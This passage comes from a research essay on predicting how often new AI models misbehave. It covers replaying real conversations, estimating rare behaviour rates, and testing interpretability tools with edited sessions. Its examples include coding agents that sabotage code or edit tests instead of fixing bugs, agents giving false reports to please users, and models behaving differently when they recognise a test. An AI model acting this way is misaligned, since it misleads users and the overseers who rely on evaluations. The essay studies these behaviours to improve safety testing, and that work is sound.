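Across three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. In the 13 cases where both methods applied and a rate changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times.

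The replays were not clearly more accurate than simply forecasting that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. They were more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average. They did better on the behaviours that changed substantially, which developers most need to know about, and were more accurate for 8 of those 11. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also not made entirely in advance. The team improved its method after the model's release, though before looking at the results, and corrected two errors after looking at them.

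To find where the errors come from, the team also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Write r(X) for model X's rate in real use and r(X → Y) for its rate when it continues conversations from model Y. Then

r(X) / r(X → Y) = [r(X) / r(X → X)] × [r(X → X) / r(X → Y)]

The first factor on the right reflects differences between the test environment and the live one, and the second reflects differences between the old and new conversations. The largest errors came mostly from the first factor. The team estimates that if the test environment had matched the live one perfectly, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

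Reproducing the environment is hardest for coding agents, because the files and websites they used may have changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools in sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to some network services. When the simulator had these resources, a second model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when it didn't. This is much closer to the 50% expected from guessing than DISH's result, but the judges and sessions were different, and few outsiders could obtain such records.

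### What the replayed traffic leaves out

Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying information first. For the ChatGPT forecasts, they left out temporary chats, business accounts, Codex and software that calls the models directly, and they had to drop conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore describe everyday chat better than they describe companies' coding agents or people who choose private settings for sensitive questions.

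Use also changes over time. The rate of a misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within one model than it did between successive models. Users may give a new model tasks that nobody gave the old one, especially if it comes with new tools. Each replay covers only one reply, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model or how the conversation would continue.

Researchers outside OpenAI can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. Anyone can replay WildChat with an open model and record the activations, which is an advantage for interpretability research.

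### When the behaviour is rare

A realistic test may still be too small. Suppose a coding agent completes 1,000 test sessions without sabotaging the user's code. If its true rate of sabotage is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. If p is 0.3%, that chance is about 5%, so at the 95% confidence level the test can't rule out rates up to about 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 cases in a million real sessions.

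As a rule of thumb, n sessions without a case rule out only rates above about 3/n. To rule out a rate above one case per million sessions, a tester would need about three million clean sessions that resemble real use. Running more sessions doesn't help if the model behaves well because it recognises the test.

Replaying traffic on a large scale doesn't remove this limit. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a replay of one million would have less than a 10% chance of including. They searched about 700,000 real replies by GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none, but this rules out only kinds that occur more than about 29 times per million, and only if the search would have detected any kind that appeared at least ten times.

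Testers can get a lower upper limit by concentrating on situations where the behaviour is most likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent might sabotage code only when the code fails a test, and that such failures occur in 1% of sessions. If testers draw 1,000 sessions from that 1% and find no sabotage, the upper limit is 0.3% of 1%, or 30 cases per million sessions. This assumes that sabotage never happens in the other 99%, so testers should still choose some sessions at random.

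### Keeping a known cause in a natural session

The more closely a test resembles deployment, the less its designers know about why the model behaves as it does. They know the circuit in an InterpBench network and the planted behaviour in a model organism, but in a replayed session they know only what the model did, and perhaps how often. If an interpretability tool attributes an agent's false report to a wish to please the user, the designers have no known cause to check that explanation against.

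Designers can recover part of the answer key by changing one thing in a real session. Suppose a coding agent edited a test instead of fixing the bug, and a tool's output suggests that the agent did so because the user had written "this has to be working by noon". The tool can be checked as follows:

1. Cut the session off just before the agent edits the test.
2. Have the agent continue from there 100 times, and count how often it edits the test.
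3. Replace the sentence about noon with one that sets no deadline, and repeat.
4. Make another change that shouldn't matter, such as rewording a comment in the code, and repeat.

If the agent edits the test in 30 of 100 runs with the deadline and 10 of 100 without it, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 11, so the deadline has a real effect in this session. The harmless change shows how much the result moves when the text is edited at all. A tool succeeds if it identifies the deadline before anyone runs the experiment and does so more often than a language model that has only read the session.

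The experiment on prompt edits used the same logic, and none of the interpretability tools improved predictions there. Using real sessions would extend it to long inputs and tool use. It would also remove one obstacle to activation patching, which is that two separate sessions lack matching positions. Here the text is fixed up to the agent's next step, and replacing a sentence with one of equal token length keeps every position aligned. The experimenter can then patch activations from one version into the other and see whether the agent becomes less likely to edit the test.

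The method works best for behaviour that recurs often when the agent continues from the same point. If calculator hacking occurred in only 35 of every 100,000 continuations of a session, even thousands of continuations would yield too few cases to compare. Designers would have to look for sessions where the hacking is frequent, and these may not be typical. The edit shows that the deadline mattered, but not which components responded to it.

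Other designs add something known to a natural session. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe LURE, which replays a real agent's session and adds a test prompt at the end, so the designers know what they are testing while the model sees a realistic history. The long prompts for Gemini's probes similarly contained known attacks hidden among ordinary code. Designers could also have a model organism continue real sessions. They would know which behaviour they had planted, and the inputs would be as varied as those of real users, though the behaviour would still be artificial.

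Varying the realism of the environment separately from the content of the task would help to explain evaluation awareness. For example, designers could run an ordinary task and a suspicious one, each in both a real harness and an imitation. If the model misbehaves more on the suspicious task in the real harness than in the imitation, with the same wording, the environment is responsible. The designers could then repeat all four runs while subtracting the direction linked to recognising a test. If the subtraction changes behaviour mainly where the model had recognised the test, and hardly at all elsewhere, that is much stronger evidence that it reveals how the model would otherwise have behaved.
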